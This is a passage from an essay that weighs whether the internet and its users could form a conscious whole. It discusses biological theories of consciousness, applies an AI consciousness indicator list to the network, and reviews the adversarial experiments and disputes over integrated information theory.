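Other theorists think better organisation would not be enough to make the internet conscious. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive. He thinks the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, and that its most basic predictions are about the state of the body, including its temperature, heartbeat and blood chemistry. An animal has to keep these within narrow limits to survive. On his account, emotions are how this regulation feels to the animal.

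Like Jaeger, Seth doubts that anyone can separate what a living thing does from what it is made of. A neuron's activity depends on the cell's energy supply and chemistry, and changes the cell in turn. He compares a simulated brain to a simulated storm, which doesn't make anything wet. A functionalist will reply that a simulated calculator really does add, so some things survive simulation. The comparison therefore helps only someone who already suspects that experience, like rain, can't be produced by simulating it.

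The philosopher Evan Thompson connects mind with life more generally in *Mind in Life* (2007). Food matters even to a bacterium, as Jaeger also points out, and Thompson sees this as the simplest case of something mattering to someone, with human feeling as a far more elaborate development of it. The German psychiatrist and philosopher Thomas Fuchs emphasizes the whole body more. He holds that all experience rests on a background feeling of being alive, which arises from the constant exchange between the brain and the heart, gut, muscles and hormones.

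All three accounts give reason to doubt that a mind running only on machines would be conscious, even if it were superintelligent, because they concern experience rather than performance. They also give reason, though less directly, to doubt that the internet and its users together would be conscious, because the network has no metabolism apart from that of its users.

Heylighen could answer that global society is alive because it is autopoietic, meaning that it produces its own parts. Francisco Varela, who developed the concept of autopoiesis with Humberto Maturana, thought it should apply to something like a cell, which makes its own molecules and the membrane that encloses them. He objected to applying it to societies and did not see how that could be done.

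The weakness of the biological accounts is that nobody has shown which feature of life matters. Metabolism can't be sufficient, because a brain under deep anaesthesia still metabolises. It may be necessary, but the only evidence is that every being we confidently regard as conscious is alive. Those beings are also all carbon-based and descended from other living things, so the evidence doesn't single out metabolism. Seth presents his view as plausible rather than proven.

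### How the network scores on a list of indicators

Since no theory of consciousness is generally accepted, the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Robert Long and their colleagues use several at once. In *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), which builds on their longer report from 2023, they collect features that different theories associate with consciousness and look for them in AI systems. They set no threshold, but they think that the more of these indicators a system has, the more seriously we should take the possibility that it is conscious. They leave out integrated information theory because, on that theory, consciousness depends on the hardware and not on what the hardware computes.

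They devised the list for AI, not for networks of people. Its main indicators apply to the internet with its users roughly as follows:

| Indicator | In the network as a whole |
|---|---|
| Signals loop back to earlier stages | Present, since people and programs constantly respond to responses |
| Separate inputs form one organised scene | Absent, though some services combine many sensors |
| Specialised systems work in parallel | Present |
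| A narrow workspace broadcasts to all of them | Partly present in major news |
| The system checks which of its own perceptions are reliable | Found in parts, such as spam filters and fact-checkers |
| The system models its own attention | Mostly absent, since companies track users' attention for their own purposes |
| The system predicts its inputs and learns from errors | Found in parts, such as weather services |
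| Agency | Found in parts |
| Embodiment | Found in parts |

To have agency, a system must learn from feedback and choose its outputs to pursue goals, preferably weighing conflicting goals. Many companies and programs online do this, but the internet as a whole has no procedure for choosing between their goals.

Embodiment is much easier to achieve by this list's definition than by Seth's or Thompson's. A system needs only to model how its outputs change its inputs and use that model in perception or control. A robot with no metabolism could do this. The best candidate on a global scale is climate science, which predicts how human emissions will change what thermometers and satellites record. However, many separate governments use those predictions, and they often disagree about what to do.

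The network's score depends heavily on whether features of its parts count. Every user has most or all of the indicators, so counting users' features could give the network a nearly perfect score, but any group of people, such as a queue at a bus stop, would then score as high. If only features of the whole count, the network has two clear indicators, as do large companies and economies. Even a high score would mean little unless someone could show that the features worked together in one system.

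### How far to trust the theories

The most ambitious test of integrated information theory and global workspace theory appeared in *Nature* in 2025. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on what each predicted, and the Cogitate Consortium ran the experiments. They showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and recorded their brain activity in three ways.

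Because people go on seeing a picture for as long as it is there, supporters of integrated information theory expected areas at the back of the brain to stay synchronised the whole time. Some activity there lasted as long as the picture, but the synchronisation didn't. Workspace theorists expected the front of the brain to ignite when a picture appeared and again when it vanished. The researchers found information about the pictures there, but generally no second ignition, and little trace of some details that people had clearly seen.

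Both theories therefore failed important tests, but neither was refuted, because a supporter can blame the measurements or the assumptions that link the theory to particular brain areas. The experiment also did not test the exclusion rule, which determines whether an internet mind that includes its users could exist.

When the first results came out in 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They argued that the experiment had tested claims about brain areas that don't follow from the theory's core. In 2025, many of them repeated the charge in *Nature Neuroscience*, where Tononi and his colleagues defended the theory. Its supporters named a prediction in advance and saw it fail, which doesn't look like pseudoscience, but the critics are right that the theory's core is much harder to test than its claims about the brain.

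In 2019 Adrien Doerig and three colleagues argued that experiments relying on what subjects say or do cannot test integrated information theory. Any network with feedback has a one-way equivalent that gives the same responses, at least for a limited time. Tononi and Koch accept this, and hold that the one-way version would feel nothing even if it behaved exactly like a person. But both networks would describe the same experiences in the same words, so no such experiment could show that one of them was wrong.

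The theory's best evidence comes from tests on patients, in which doctors send a magnetic pulse into the brain and record the electrical response. In conscious people the response is widespread and varied, while in deep sleep or under anaesthesia it stays local or becomes uniform. The theory grew, according to *Integrated information theory* (2026), from the idea that a conscious brain combines integration with variety, and these results support that idea. But someone can accept it without believing that Φ *is* consciousness, a stronger claim that has odd consequences. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that a simple, regular network of logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain, and Tononi accepted that a plain grid of such gates could be conscious.

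Tononi and Koch propose to test the theory first on people who can report their experiences, then to extend it to unresponsive patients, newborn babies, other animals and machines. Extending it to a patient who cannot speak is reasonable because her brain closely resembles the brains researchers have already tested. The internet is very different from those brains, and no one could distinguish a report of its own experience from the reports of its users.
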